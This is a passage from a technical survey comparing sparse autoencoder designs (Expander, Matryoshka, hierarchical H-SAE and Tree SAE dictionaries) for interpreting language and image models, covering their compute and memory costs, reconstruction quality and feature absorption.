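Sparse kernels, routing and factored encoders all leave the decoder at full size. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) makes the decoder sparse. Before training, a random mask picks s of the d positions in each latent's decoder column, and the other entries stay at zero. The encoder reuses the same weights, so each latent also depends on only those s positions of the input. Together, the encoder and decoder have sM weights, plus offsets, instead of 2Md.

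With s = 7, the 16-million-latent example would have about 117 million weights. These weights, their gradients and the optimizer state would take less than 2 GB, compared with 2.2 TB for the dense dictionary.

Masks of this type can be expanders, meaning that every small group of latents covers almost as many different positions as it could. Ten latents with seven entries each would cover 70 positions if no entries coincided. If the mask allows a shortfall ε of at most 0.1, any ten of these latents cover at least 63. When latents mostly occupy their own positions, other small groups can't easily produce the same pattern.

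Mendoza-Smith proves that under certain conditions no other group can imitate it at all. The theorem requires two things:

- Every group of up to 2k latents must cover its positions with a shortfall of at most ε. The groups have size 2k because two competing explanations with k latents each can involve that many.
- The weights within each column must be similar in size. The measure is β, which is √s times the largest absolute weight in any column, with all columns scaled to length 1. It equals 1 when all the weights in a column have the same size, and it is larger when a few dominate.

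If 2β²ε < 1, then an activation that is an exact sum of k weighted columns has only one explanation with k latents.

The dictionaries in the experiments don't meet this condition, and simple counting shows that many of them couldn't. With k = 64, the theorem concerns groups of 128 latents, and Pythia-70M's activation vectors have length 512. With s = 7, the 128 latents have 896 nonzero entries for 512 positions, so ε is at least 0.43, and the theorem applies only if the weights in every column are nearly equal. With s = 50, ε is at least 0.92 and no weights can satisfy the condition. Mendoza-Smith also estimated both quantities for trained dictionaries, found them well outside the guaranteed range, and offers the theorem as a motivation for the design.

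Even where the theorem holds, the trained encoder may not find the unique explanation, and the latents in that explanation may not match features of the language model. Dense dictionaries have no better guarantee, because researchers know little about whether ordinary SAEs meet such conditions, as *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out.

### How much quality the thinning loses

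The largest saving came on layer 12 of Qwen2.5-3B, with 16,384 latents and seven entries per column. The decoder had 114,688 learned values, 293 times fewer than the dense decoder's 33.6 million. The thinned dictionary recovered 0.828 of the loss, or 84% of the dense dictionary's 0.983. Thinning reduced loss recovery more on Llama-3.2-1B. The last column of the table shows a small dense dictionary with as many decoder values as the thinned one.

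| Model, layer 12 | Entries per column | Expander SAE | Dense, 16,384 latents | Dense, equal decoder values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 7 | 0.828 | 0.983 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30 | 0.894 | 0.983 | 0.906 (240 latents) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 102 | 0.919 | 0.983 | 0.945 (816 latents) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7 | 0.608 | 0.958 | not tested |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30 | 0.707 | 0.958 | 0.767 (240 latents) |
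| Llama-3.2-1B | 102 | 0.758 | 0.958 | 0.873 (816 latents) |

On both models, a dense dictionary with 240 latents did better than a thinned one with 16,384. This suggests that thousands of thinned latents add little to reconstruction, though 240 latents are too few to catalogue a model's concepts. On Pythia-70M, however, the thinned dictionaries did better, by 0.10 to 0.21.

Part of the shortfall comes from the encoder. Mendoza-Smith replaced it with orthogonal matching pursuit, a slower method that picks latents one at a time and recalculates the values of all those chosen so far after each pick. This raised the seven-entry Qwen dictionary from 0.828 to 0.901. The 30-entry dictionaries roughly matched the 240-latent dense ones but still trailed the 816-latent dense ones.

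The mask itself probably causes much of the rest. If the model represents a concept as a direction spread evenly over all 2,048 positions, the cosine similarity between that direction and a column with seven entries is at most √(7/2,048), or about 0.06, so many latents would have to combine to write it. The mask may also make thinned latents harder to interpret. Two language models rated the coherence of 25 latents from each of three Pythia-70M dictionaries on a scale from 1 to 5. The dense dictionary averaged 3.59, the one with 200 entries per column 3.72, and the one with seven entries 2.83.

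All these dictionaries were trained on only 200,000 tokens, reused about six times, while the Switch SAEs were trained on about 820 million. The wide dense baseline was therefore probably undertrained too. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-3B, a dense dictionary with 816 latents had lower error than one with 16,384. Mendoza-Smith attributes this to simpler activations at that layer, but a shortage of data could have the same effect. A longer run would probably help the dense dictionary more, because it has far more weights to fit, so the 84% figure could fall.

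### Smaller files, but no faster

On Pythia-70M, thinning the dictionary to seven entries per column shrank its stored size from about 16 MB to 0.24 MB, which helps anyone who publishes or downloads dictionaries for every layer of a model.

Thinning the encoder did not save time. On an A10G graphics processor, the encoder with seven entries per column processed 1.8 million tokens per second and the dense one 2.2 million, although the thinned encoder needs 73 times fewer multiplications. Its speed hardly changed between 7 and 200 entries per column, so the number of multiplications was not the limit. Thinning did speed up matching pursuit, because Mendoza-Smith wrote special code for it that skips the zeros. Matching pursuit processed about 11,600 tokens per second with seven entries per column and 207 with a dense dictionary, both far slower than an ordinary encoder.

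Training may not save memory either, because the published formula multiplies a full d × M matrix by the mask. To train the 16-million-latent example in 2 GB, a program would have to store and update only the unmasked entries.

KronSAE has an advantage here because its detectors form an ordinary dense matrix with fewer rows, which graphics processors handle well. When Kurochkin and colleagues timed forward and backward passes, KronSAE scaled better than a dictionary with a dense encoder.

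### Has anyone built these at a million latents?

No published KronSAE, product-key or Expander dictionary appears to have reached a million latents. The widest KronSAE dictionary had 262,144, the widest product-key dictionary about 295,000, and the widest Expander dictionary 16,384. The first two were for models with under half a billion parameters. The large public suites haven't adopted these designs. He et al., for example, used dense encoders and decoders throughout their suite.

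The million-latent dictionary that chanind-goodfire trained on a single H100 was also unfactored. Each step of 4,096 tokens took 0.78 seconds, so a billion tokens would take a little over two days. That speed is a practical baseline for factored or thinned dictionaries of the same width. The run stored numbers at lower precision, which would also work with a factored or thinned dictionary.

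## Do Matryoshka dictionaries save compute?

A Matryoshka dictionary changes only the training loss. It saves no compute on a single dictionary, because the encoder still scores every latent, and training takes 10% to 50% longer in published measurements. When researchers need dictionaries of several sizes, it can save up to about half the compute, because one run produces a usable dictionary at each size. The stronger argument for it is that it greatly reduces feature absorption, a problem that can make extra width less useful.

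### How the nested loss works

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, named the design after Russian nesting dolls. They choose a series of sizes m_1 < m_2 < … < m_n, where the last is the full width M. The first m_i latents form a prefix, and each prefix has to reconstruct the activation without help from later latents:

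x̂_i = W_dec[first m_i columns] × z[first m_i entries] + b

loss = ‖x − x̂_1‖² + ‖x − x̂_2‖² + … + ‖x − x̂_n‖² + auxiliary loss

The encoder runs once, so a latent has the same value in every prefix that contains it. The earliest latents appear in all n reconstructions, while the last group appears only in the final one. This pushes early latents towards general concepts that help with many tokens and leaves more specific concepts to later latents.

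Suppose the direction (1, 0) stands for punctuation and (0, 1) for whatever distinguishes a comma from other marks. A comma then has the activation (1, 1) and any other mark has (1, 0). An ordinary dictionary with two latents can reconstruct both perfectly with one active latent per token. In this solution, called absorption, the general latent outputs (1, 0) for other marks but is inactive on commas, where the comma latent outputs (1, 1) by itself.

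In this example, the Matryoshka prefix contains only the general latent. If that latent is inactive on a comma, the prefix outputs (0, 0) and its squared error is 1² + 1² = 2. If it is active, the prefix outputs (1, 0) and the error is 1. The full dictionary can reach zero error either way, but when the general latent is active, the comma latent must add only (0, 1) to avoid overshooting. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the loss on every comma but uses one fewer active latent. If the added loss outweighs the sparsity benefit, the general latent keeps activating on commas.

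### What one nested run costs

The program decodes each group once, adds its contribution to a running total, and compares that total with the activation, so five prefixes don't require five full decoding passes. Each prefix adds only a few arithmetic operations on vectors of length d, which is negligible next to 2Md for the encoder. The measured slowdown is much larger than the added arithmetic would explain, probably because the program splits one large multiplication into several smaller ones and moves more data.

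Bussmann and colleagues report that training with five nested sizes takes about 50% longer. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, used OpenAI's sparse kernel with three sizes, and each step took about 25% longer. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) report the lowest overheads in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, based on training runs on eight H200 chips. Nesting added 10% to training time with two sizes and 16,384 latents. With three sizes, it added 17% at 65,536 latents, 12% at 131,072 and 10% at 524,288. They timed each width only once, so the differences between widths may be noise, but the overhead does not appear to grow with dictionary size.

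A Matryoshka dictionary could save compute by replacing a sweep of separately trained dictionaries of different sizes. Training five dictionaries with 1/16, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and all of the full width on the same number of tokens takes 1.94 times as much compute as training the largest alone. A nested run with no overhead would therefore save 48%, and adding smaller sizes by further halving could never bring the saving above half.

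The saving is smaller if the researcher would have trained each dictionary only until it converged. Total compute then grows as about M^1.65 under the rule from GPT-4, so the four smaller dictionaries together add only 46% to the compute of the largest.

| Extra time for the nested run | Saving, equal tokens for all sizes | Saving, each size trained to convergence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 32% |
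| 10% | 43% | 25% |
| 25% | 35% | 15% |
| 50% | 23% | −3% |

These figures exclude harvesting, which all five dictionaries can share. In the 16-million-latent example with sparse kernels, an equal-token sweep would take one A100 about 6 years, and a nested run with 10% overhead would take about 3.5 years. Training only the full-width dictionary would take about 3 years, so nesting adds compute for someone who wants only that dictionary.

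### Using a short prefix later

A trained Matryoshka dictionary can also save compute when it is used. Someone who needs only broad concepts can run just the first latents, and the encoder's compute falls in proportion. In the example, the first sixteenth of the dictionary is about a million latents. Scoring them takes 8.6 × 10^9 FLOPs per token, compared with 1.4 × 10^11 for the full dictionary. That is less compute than the forward pass of the 7-billion-parameter model takes.

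Results conflict on whether a prefix is as good as a separate dictionary of the same size. Bussmann and colleagues trained a nested dictionary with 36,864 latents and compared its five prefixes with five ordinary dictionaries of matching size and sparsity. The ordinary dictionaries explained more variance, although the gap in how well the model still predicted text narrowed for longer prefixes. Peter and Søgaard found the opposite on Gemma 2 2B. The first 16,384 latents of their 65,536-latent nested dictionary reconstructed activations better than an ordinary dictionary of the same size. They trained on only 50 million tokens, at an early layer, and used a different activation rule, any of which could explain the disagreement.

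Peter and Søgaard also tested a simpler way to get several dictionary sizes from one training run. Reordering the latents of an ordinary SAE doesn't change its output, so they sorted a trained SAE's latents by mean squared activation and kept the first part. This works because a small share of the latents accounts for most of the reconstruction. The nested dictionary reconstructed better at every size they tried, but the ordinary latents were easier to interpret, as measured by how well a language model could predict a latent's activations from a written description of it. Within the nested dictionary, the average correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.74 for the innermost latents and 0.57 for the outermost.

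A researcher can therefore get much of the saving on a sweep by sorting an ordinary wide dictionary, without changing how it is trained. Nesting takes extra training time, which is worthwhile only if it produces better latents.

### Fewer gaps in the general latents

Bussmann and colleagues first extended the toy model of Chanin and colleagues to a tree of parent and child features, and trained two SAEs with 20 latents each on it. The ordinary SAE showed the same absorption as before, while the nested one recovered the parents and children almost exactly. The tree had about as many features as the space had dimensions, so the test involved hardly any superposition.

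In a small language model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". With 1,000 latents, the female-words latent no longer activated on "Lily", because a separate latent for that name activated instead. A nested dictionary with 25,000 latents also had a latent for "Lily", but its general female-words latent still activated on the name.

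The main experiment used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, 65,536 latents and 500 million tokens. The nested sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. Both dictionaries in the table below use BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that keeps the highest scores across a whole batch. This makes k an average, here 40, so difficult tokens can have more active latents.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Nested BatchTopK |
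|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate, first-letter test | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The small loss in reconstruction is expected when a dictionary avoids absorption. When more latents were active, the two dictionaries preserved the model's predictions about equally well.

The nested dictionary was better on practical tests too. It beat ordinary BatchTopK at every sparsity level tested on sparse probing, where a classifier has to detect a concept from a single latent, over 35 tasks. It also did considerably better on two tests of concept erasure. In one, researchers train a classifier on data where profession and gender are correlated, then switch off the latents for gender and check whether the classifier still recognises the profession. In the other, they switch off the latents for one class and check whether accuracy falls only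 for that class.

Bussmann and colleagues also varied the number of nested sizes, in shorter runs of 200 million tokens. Three sizes preserved the model's predictions better than five but gave more absorption and worse erasure. Ten sizes reduced absorption slightly more than five, but made predictions significantly worse and the latents significantly harder for a language model to explain. They also tried weighting each prefix's loss by the number of latents it added, which gives the small prefixes less influence. Predictions then matched those of the ordinary dictionary, but absorption and erasure got worse. The improvement in absorption and erasure therefore depends on how much reconstruction quality the researcher is willing to give up.

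### Do ordinary dictionaries get worse as they grow?

If ordinary dictionaries become less useful as they widen, reducing the compute needed to widen them achieves little. Bussmann and colleagues found signs of this between about 4,000 and 65,000 latents. Ordinary designs often got worse on practical tests as they widened, while nested ones improved or stayed level on almost all of them.

Vafaii and colleagues extended the comparison to 524,288 latents in October 2026, again on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and found no decline in scores. They used the 113-task classification benchmark mentioned earlier and RAVEL, which tests whether changing selected latents alters one attribute of something without changing its others. From 16,384 to 524,288 latents, single-latent accuracy rose from 0.767 to 0.773 for ordinary BatchTopK and from 0.768 to 0.774 for the nested version. RAVEL scores rose from 0.729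 to 0.748 for ordinary BatchTopK and from 0.731 to 0.743 for the nested version. Both designs gained very little from being 32 times wider, and nesting made almost no difference.

The two studies probably disagree because they used different levels of sparsity. Bussmann and colleagues averaged their scaling results over 40, 80 and 160 active latents. Vafaii and colleagues chose whichever sparsity scored best in each case, which was always between 200 and 800 active latents. Absorption can save an active latent, but this helps less when hundreds are active.

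The same study also scored Google's older Gemma Scope dictionaries for this layer, which use JumpReLU without nesting. The table gives single-latent accuracy on the 113 tasks.

| Latents | About 20 active | About 70 active | Most active (207 to 445) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16K | 0.734 | 0.763 | 0.773 |
| 32K | 0.738 | 0.761 | 0.775 |
| 65K | 0.736 | 0.765 | 0.779 |
| 131K | 0.728 | 0.755 | 0.781 |
| 262K | 0.724 | 0.751 | 0.773 |
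| 524K | 0.713 | 0.752 | 0.774 |
| 1M | 0.703 | 0.753 | 0.779 |

With about 20 active latents, accuracy falls steadily as dictionary width grows beyond 32K. With about 70, close to the k = 64 of the 16-million-latent example, accuracy drops by about one percentage point between 65K and 131K and then levels off. With more than 200, width makes no clear difference. Google trained the wider dictionaries on at least as many tokens as the narrower ones, so shorter training can't explain the decline, though each latent got fewer examples.

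On these tests, then, extra width somewhat hurts very sparse dictionaries and helps dense ones little. But the tests mostly involve common concepts, not the rare ones that extra width is meant to cover. Vafaii and colleagues did not measure absorption or erasure, where nesting had its largest advantages.

Their own design did improve with width. It has no encoder and computes each token's active latents over repeated steps, in which latents that explain the same part of the activation suppress one another. Accuracy rose from 0.771 to 0.789 over the same range of widths, and the RAVEL score rose from 0.786 to 0.827. Training took 12 to 14 times as long as for BatchTopK at equal width. But with only 16,384 latents, it already had a higher RAVEL score than BatchTopK at any width, even 524,288 latents, so finding the right latents mattered more on that test than having 32 times as many. It also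 trained in about half the time of the 524,288-latent BatchTopK dictionary.

### What the absorption argument assumes

The comma example assumed that the general latent pointed exactly along the punctuation direction. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, September 2026) shows that the nested loss does not guarantee this alignment. It studies a parent concept with several children, each of which adds its own direction to the parent's, and a smallest prefix that holds one latent. The loss on that prefix favours the single direction that best reconstructs the data, which can include parts of the children's directions. Concluding that it matches the parent's direction requires a further assumption, such as symmetry among the children.

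The comma example shows how this can fail. If half of all punctuation marks are commas, the best single direction for the one-latent prefix is about (0.85, 0.53), which is 32 degrees away from pure punctuation at (1, 0). The loss on the full dictionary pulls the latent back towards (1, 0), so the trained direction ends up between the two. The problem is smaller in large, balanced families. With 100 equally common kinds of punctuation, each with its own direction, the best single direction is only about 6 degrees off.

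Zhang and colleagues also find a drawback when the assumption does hold. They apply a penalty λ to each active latent and let α be the size of the part that distinguishes a child from its parent. When k children are present at once, an ordinary dictionary does better with a single parent latent than with k child latents once λ reaches α²k/(k − 1). In a nested dictionary that already has the parent latent, a child latent stops being worthwhile at λ = α², which is lower. For two children and α = 1, the threshold falls from 2 to 1. Nesting could therefore make a dictionary drop specific detail at a lower penalty. This is consistent with the drop from 0.49 to 0.05, because that test measures gaps in general latents, not the loss of specific ones.

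Real absorption may not follow the parent-and-child pattern either. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) examined 7,067 latents that had taken over tokens from a first-letter latent, across 31 SAEs. None was a true child, meaning one that is active only on tokens where the letter latent should be active. In the SAEs with the most absorption, about half of the tokens these latents responded to began with a different letter. The two latents only partly overlapped, and the SAE used the more specific one on the tokens they shared.

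The nested loss can still help with such overlaps, because each prefix must reconstruct the input without later latents, whether or not they are children. But it helps only if the general latent is in an earlier group than the latent that would absorb it. Two latents in the same group appear in the same reconstructions, so nesting doesn't stop one from absorbing the other. In the Gemma 2 2B dictionary, the last group holds 34,816 of the 65,536 latents. With the same proportions, the last group of a 16-million-latent dictionary would hold 8.9 million.

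This could matter a lot for very wide dictionaries. The standard absorption test uses first letters, which are among the most common features of text. Their latents probably fall in the early groups, so the test provides little evidence about the later ones. The latent for a rarer general concept, such as a class of chemicals, could end up in the last group with the latents for its individual members. More groups would separate them better, but the version with ten sizes was already noticeably worse at preserving the model's predictions.

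Longer training alone is also unlikely to eliminate absorption. According to *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), earlier theoretical work proved that the best possible SAE merges nested features in a case with two such features.

### Which public suites use it

Google used nested training for *Gemma Scope 2*, the largest current suite of SAEs. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), which tests the suite, describes the SAEs as JumpReLU dictionaries with an added Matryoshka loss. Google DeepMind (2025) said in its announcement that the technique helps the SAEs detect more useful concepts.

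McDougall and colleagues still trained each of the suite's four widths separately, rather than using nesting to avoid a sweep. Replacing each set of four runs with one nested run would have saved at most 25% of the dictionary compute, since the widest dictionary accounts for three quarters of the total. Separate runs also let users pick a dictionary trained for the size they want. The team did try prefixes as a starting point for its multi-layer dictionaries, which take more compute. It took the first latents from each single-layer dictionary, skipping any that closely matched one already chosen from an earlier layer.

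A smaller release, described in the post *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, covers every residual-stream layer of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 1B. Its creators trained the SAEs with compute left over from a research programme. They used smaller inner sizes than Bussmann and colleagues did, to make the model's most frequent features easier to study.

### Distilling a small core

In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) looked for a small set of latents that stay useful across training runs. They trained nested dictionaries with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. After each run, they estimated how much each latent in the smallest prefix affected the model's next-token loss, and kept the smallest set that accounted for 90% of the total effect. They then froze those latents' encoder directions, reset everything else, and trained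 again. After seven runs, 197 latents had survived both of the last two selections.

These 197 latents are a starting point for new dictionaries and don't replace a wide one. Martin-Linares and Ling froze the latents' encoder directions in new 65,536-latent dictionaries, which did better than ordinary nested ones on absorption and RAVEL, but interpretability scores fell sharply in the sparsest versions. The distilled core stayed in use throughout training, whereas a random core of the same size fell almost completely out of use, so the selected directions were useful.

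The method increases total compute. Finding the core took seven full training runs. Each new dictionary then takes as much compute as an ordinary nested one, because the frozen directions make up only 0.3% of the encoder and the program still has to score all the others.

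## Can most of a hierarchical dictionary stay idle?

A hierarchical dictionary first scores a modest set of general latents, then only the specific latents under the active general ones. With about a million latents in total, it can leave over 98% of them unscored on each token, and its forward pass takes about 63 times less arithmetic than a flat dictionary of the same width. The gain in quality is much smaller than the gain in width. In the main experiment on a language model, the hierarchical dictionary matched a flat one that used only four times as much compute, even though the hierarchical one could use twice as many active latents.

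### Dogs first, then corgis

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) presents a design called the H-SAE. It builds on a finding by Kiho Park and colleagues that language models represent a category with one direction for whether the category is present and a separate low-dimensional subspace for its possible values. The vector for "corgi" is then the vector for "dog" plus a vector for what distinguishes a corgi from other dogs.

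The top level of an H-SAE is an ordinary TopK dictionary of parent latents. Each parent also has a small dictionary of child latents, which works inside that parent's own subspace. In a toy case with d = 3, let the parent "dog" have the direction (1, 0, 0) and let its subspace be the other two positions. Inside the subspace, "corgi" has the direction (1, 0) and "greyhound" has (0, 1). For the activation x = (3, 2, 0.5), the forward pass goes as follows:

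1. The program scores every parent. "Dog" scores 3 and makes the top k. A parent for vehicles scores too low, so the program skips all of its children.
2. A small matrix projects x into the subspace of "dog", which gives (2, 0.5).
3. The program scores the children of "dog", 2 for "corgi" and 0.5 for "greyhound", and keeps only the higher one.
4. A second small matrix maps the result, (2, 0), back to the full space as (0, 2, 0).
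5. The reconstruction is the parent's part plus the child's part, (3, 0, 0) + (0, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 0), with a squared error of 0.25.

The training loss adds a tenth of the error the parents make on their own, so the parents have to be useful without their children, much like the prefixes of a Matryoshka dictionary.

The parents replace the router of a Switch SAE, but each parent is also an interpretable latent whose direction is part of the reconstruction. Muchane and colleagues activate 32 parents per token instead of a single expert, and each parent adds at most one child. The one-child limit suits mutually exclusive alternatives, such as breeds, but when a token involves both a corgi and a greyhound, the "dog" parent can activate only one of them.

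### Counting the arithmetic

With P parents, c children under each, subspaces of r dimensions and k active parents, the forward pass takes about

2Pd + 4krd + 4kcr + 2kd FLOPs per token.

The table shows this calculation for 16,384 parents with 64 children each on Gemma 2 2B (d = 2,304), using the published settings of k = 32 and r = 8.

| Step | Formula | FLOPs per token |
|---|---|---|
| Score all parents | 2Pd | 7.5 × 10^7 |
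| Project into 32 subspaces and back | 4krd | 2.4 × 10^6 |
| Encode and decode the children | 4kcr | 6.6 × 10^4 |
| Add up the parents' directions | 2kd | 1.5 × 10^5 |
| Total | | 7.8 × 10^7 |

This dictionary has 1,064,960 latents. A flat encoder of that width would take 4.9 × 10^9 FLOPs per token, 65 times as many as scoring the parents and 63 times the total in the table. The projections take as much arithmetic as scoring another 2kr = 512 parents. That is negligible next to 16,384 parents, but in a dictionary with only a few hundred parents, the projections would take more compute than any other step.

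Unlike routing, the H-SAE also saves memory. A flat dictionary stores 2d weights for each latent, while the H-SAE stores only 2r for each child, plus the child's share of the parent's two projection matrices. The million-latent H-SAE has about 700 million weights, compared with 4.9 billion for the flat dictionary. The drawback is that all 64 children of a parent can read and write only within the same eight dimensions.

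For the 16-million-latent example, the same family size would mean 262,144 parents with 63 children each. Scoring the parents would take 2.1 × 10^9 FLOPs per token. With sparse kernels, training on 40 billion tokens would take about 120 days on one A100, including harvesting, the same as with 64 routed experts. But the weights, gradients and optimizer state would take up about 0.3 TB, compared with 2.2 TB for the routed version.

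The formula leaves out a penalty that Muchane and colleagues add in training. The penalty pushes each parent's encoder direction away from the other parents' decoder directions, which also keeps latents from dying. Computing it involves multiplying the parents' encoder and decoder matrices, and the product has P² entries. This multiplication happens only once per batch, so it takes P/B times as much arithmetic as scoring the parents, where B is the number of tokens in the batch. That ratio was about a half in an experiment with 16,384 parents and 32,512 tokens per batch. It would be 2 in the 16-million-latent example, and counting the backward pass, the penalty would nearly double the total compute. Muchane and colleagues do not consider the penalty crucial, so a very wide H-SAE could probably use OpenAI's auxiliary loss instead.

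### A fourfold saving on Gemma 2 2B

Muchane and colleagues stored a billion activation vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, about half of them from English Wikipedia and the rest from Wikipedias in other languages. They trained every dictionary for four passes over these vectors. The H-SAEs had 16 or 64 children per parent, and the baselines were TopK dictionaries that reconstructed activations about as well as Google's public ones for the same model.

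Adding children lowered the reconstruction error and better preserved the model's predictions. With 64 children per parent, an H-SAE performed about as well as a TopK dictionary that used four times as much compute. Compute is almost proportional to the number of latents scored, so that TopK dictionary had about four times as many latents as the H-SAE had parents. Counting the children, the H-SAE needed about 16 times as many latents and 2.3 times as many weights as the TopK dictionary for the same quality. Most of the 65-fold reduction in arithmetic was therefore offset by the need for more latents, because the extra latents do less for reconstruction than ordinary ones.

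At equal top-level width, the two designs match in compute but not in much else.

| | H-SAE, 16,384 parents × 64 | TopK, 16,384 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass, FLOPs per token | 7.8 × 10^7 | 7.6 × 10^7 |
| Total latents | 1,064,960 | 16,384 |
| Active latents per token | up to 64 | 32 |
| Weights | 7.0 × 10^8 | 7.5 × 10^7 |

The difference in active latents matters most. In OpenAI's fit to GPT-4, going from 32 to 64 active latents at about this width lowers the error as much as making the dictionary slightly more than twice as wide. If Gemma behaves similarly, the hierarchy itself might account for less than a twofold saving, and the extra active latents would account for the rest. This is a rough guess, because a child latent is more constrained than an ordinary one and the fit comes from another model. Comparing against a TopK baseline with k = 64 would test this directly.

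Muchane and colleagues report that the H-SAE trained slightly faster than a TopK dictionary with the auxiliary loss. By their count, the children and the auxiliary loss add the same amount of arithmetic, but their simple implementation of the loss used memory heavily. They give no timings and did not try to make either program efficient. The result still suggests that the children add little running time, less than the 10% slowdown in the routed SAE with published timings. A batch of 32,512 tokens activates each of 16,384 parents about 64 times on average, so a chip can reuse the weights of each small dictionary within a batch.

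The evidence on interpretability is mostly about the parents. On the first-letter test, the H-SAE had less absorption than TopK, and its rate rose more slowly with width. Muchane and colleagues also translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight most active latents on the last token of each version. Between English and French, an average of 8.4 latents out of a possible 16 differed for the H-SAE and 9.8 for TopK. Across all six language pairs, the H-SAE's average was 14% to 20% lower than TopK's, so it had fewer separate copies of a concept for different languages.

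In their examples of children, a parent for marriage had children for divorce and engagement, and a parent for the Bay Area had a child for Stanford. They chose examples in which the child was strongly active, but in a smaller test on the vectors that Gemma uses to choose its output words, the children were only weakly active most of the time.

### Concepts with several parents, or none

Stanford is both a university and a place in the Bay Area. In an H-SAE, a Stanford child under "Bay Area" cannot activate when that parent is outside the top 32, even if a "university" parent is active. The dictionary can hold a second copy under "university", but this is the same duplication that occurs with routed experts. When both parents are active, the two copies may use two active latents for one concept.

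*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how common this is. The researchers trained several kinds of SAE on image representations and counted one latent as a parent of another if it was active in at least about 90% of the cases where the other was. In a TopK dictionary trained on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, they found 3,011 such links to about 1,960 child latents, an average of 1.5 parents per child. In a Matryoshka variant that nests levels of sparsity instead of widths, the average was 2.1. Some of these links will be coincidences, but making a strict tree would mean cutting a third to a half of them or duplicating the children.

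About two thirds of the TopK latents had no place in the graph. This overstates how many concepts lack a parent, because the procedure discards small groups and absorption stops the parent from firing, which hides the link. But concepts without a parent do limit the saving, because an H-SAE has to make them top-level latents, which are scored on every token. If 200,000 of a million latents belonged at the top level, the encoder's saving could not exceed fivefold, however the rest were arranged.

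In *From Atoms to Trees*, Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026) leave some features, also a fifth, without a parent in their hierarchy because they think some features don't fit a taxonomy. They chose this figure rather than measuring it, so the true share is unknown.

### Do the learned trees reflect meaning?

Grandien and colleagues also trained H-SAEs, and matched them to TopK SAEs more closely than the original experiment did. Both designs had about 6,140 latents, 64 of them active, and nearly the same number of weights. The H-SAE left a larger fraction of the variance unexplained than the TopK SAE on all three image encoders: 0.115 against 0.110 on CLIP, 0.265 against 0.203 on DINOv2, and 0.217 against 0.192 on Gemma 4 E2B. By the compute formula, its forward pass took less than a quarter as much arithmetic, so the higher error may still be a reasonable trade.

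The children did worse. Grandien and colleagues measured how often a child was more specific than its parent, judging by the similarity among the images that activated each one. The human-made ImageNet hierarchy scores 0.94 and random pairs would score 0.5, but the H-SAE scored close to zero. One parent responded coherently to kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection to it, and the images that most activated one of them had no visible theme.

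These H-SAEs had only 361 parents, each with 16 children. With 32 parents active at a time, the average parent was active on about 9% of inputs, which is too often for a concept like "dog". On CLIP and DINOv2, the H-SAEs also received about a tenth as many training updates as the TopK dictionaries, although they made more passes through the data. A language-model H-SAE with thousands of parents could have better children, but no one has scored those children systematically, so the million latents in the compute calculation are directions that may not each represent a concept.

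Good reconstruction does not show that an SAE has found the right features. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* reports almost perfect reconstruction in 200 training runs on synthetic data with known features, yet no run recovered the full set of features. Those runs used ordinary SAEs with an L1 penalty, and it is an open question whether hierarchical SAEs would do better on the same data.

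A child latent that is active only when its parent is doesn't necessarily share the parent's meaning either. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a parent for expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", whose child responded to "Republican" and "Democrat". The parent was active whenever the child was, but only weakly and apparently incidentally. Another latent was active on 20% of tokens with no discernible meaning, so it counted as a perfect parent for many unrelated latents. *Tree SAE* therefore adds a second condition, that the decoder directions of both parent and child must point towards the child's concept.

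### Trees that change during training, and deeper ones

In an H-SAE, each child keeps its original parent, so a rarely active parent leaves all its children mostly idle. The Tree SAE moves children that have been inactive for 10 million tokens to parents with more unexplained error. Its children have full-length directions, and several children of one parent can be active together. On GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 latents, Cao and colleagues found that two-level and four-level versions reconstructed better than TopK and Matryoshka dictionaries and had about as little absorption as Matryoshka.

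This is evidence that a dictionary can let children activate only when their parents do, without losing quality at equal width. The shortfall that Grandien and colleagues found may come from the H-SAE's narrower rules, such as one child per parent and a small fixed subspace. Cao and colleagues designed the tree to improve the latents, not to save compute, but the same restriction would let a program skip computing the children of inactive parents. The Tree SAE still had more dead latents than other designs, and some of its pairs failed the test of shared meaning.

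Luo and colleagues trained a four-level hierarchy on Gemma 2 2B with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents. Every 5,000 steps, they set each latent's parent to the most similar latent in the next coarser level. At the finest level, the hierarchy explained 71.0% of the variance, compared with 71.2% for a separately trained SAE. It scored 0.92 for avoiding absorption, where 1 is best, and the separate SAE scored 0.84. But none of this hierarchy can stay idle. Each level is a complete SAE, so the program scores 30,720 latents to get a finest level of 16,384. A child can also be active when its parent is not, so skipping the children of inactive parents would change the result.

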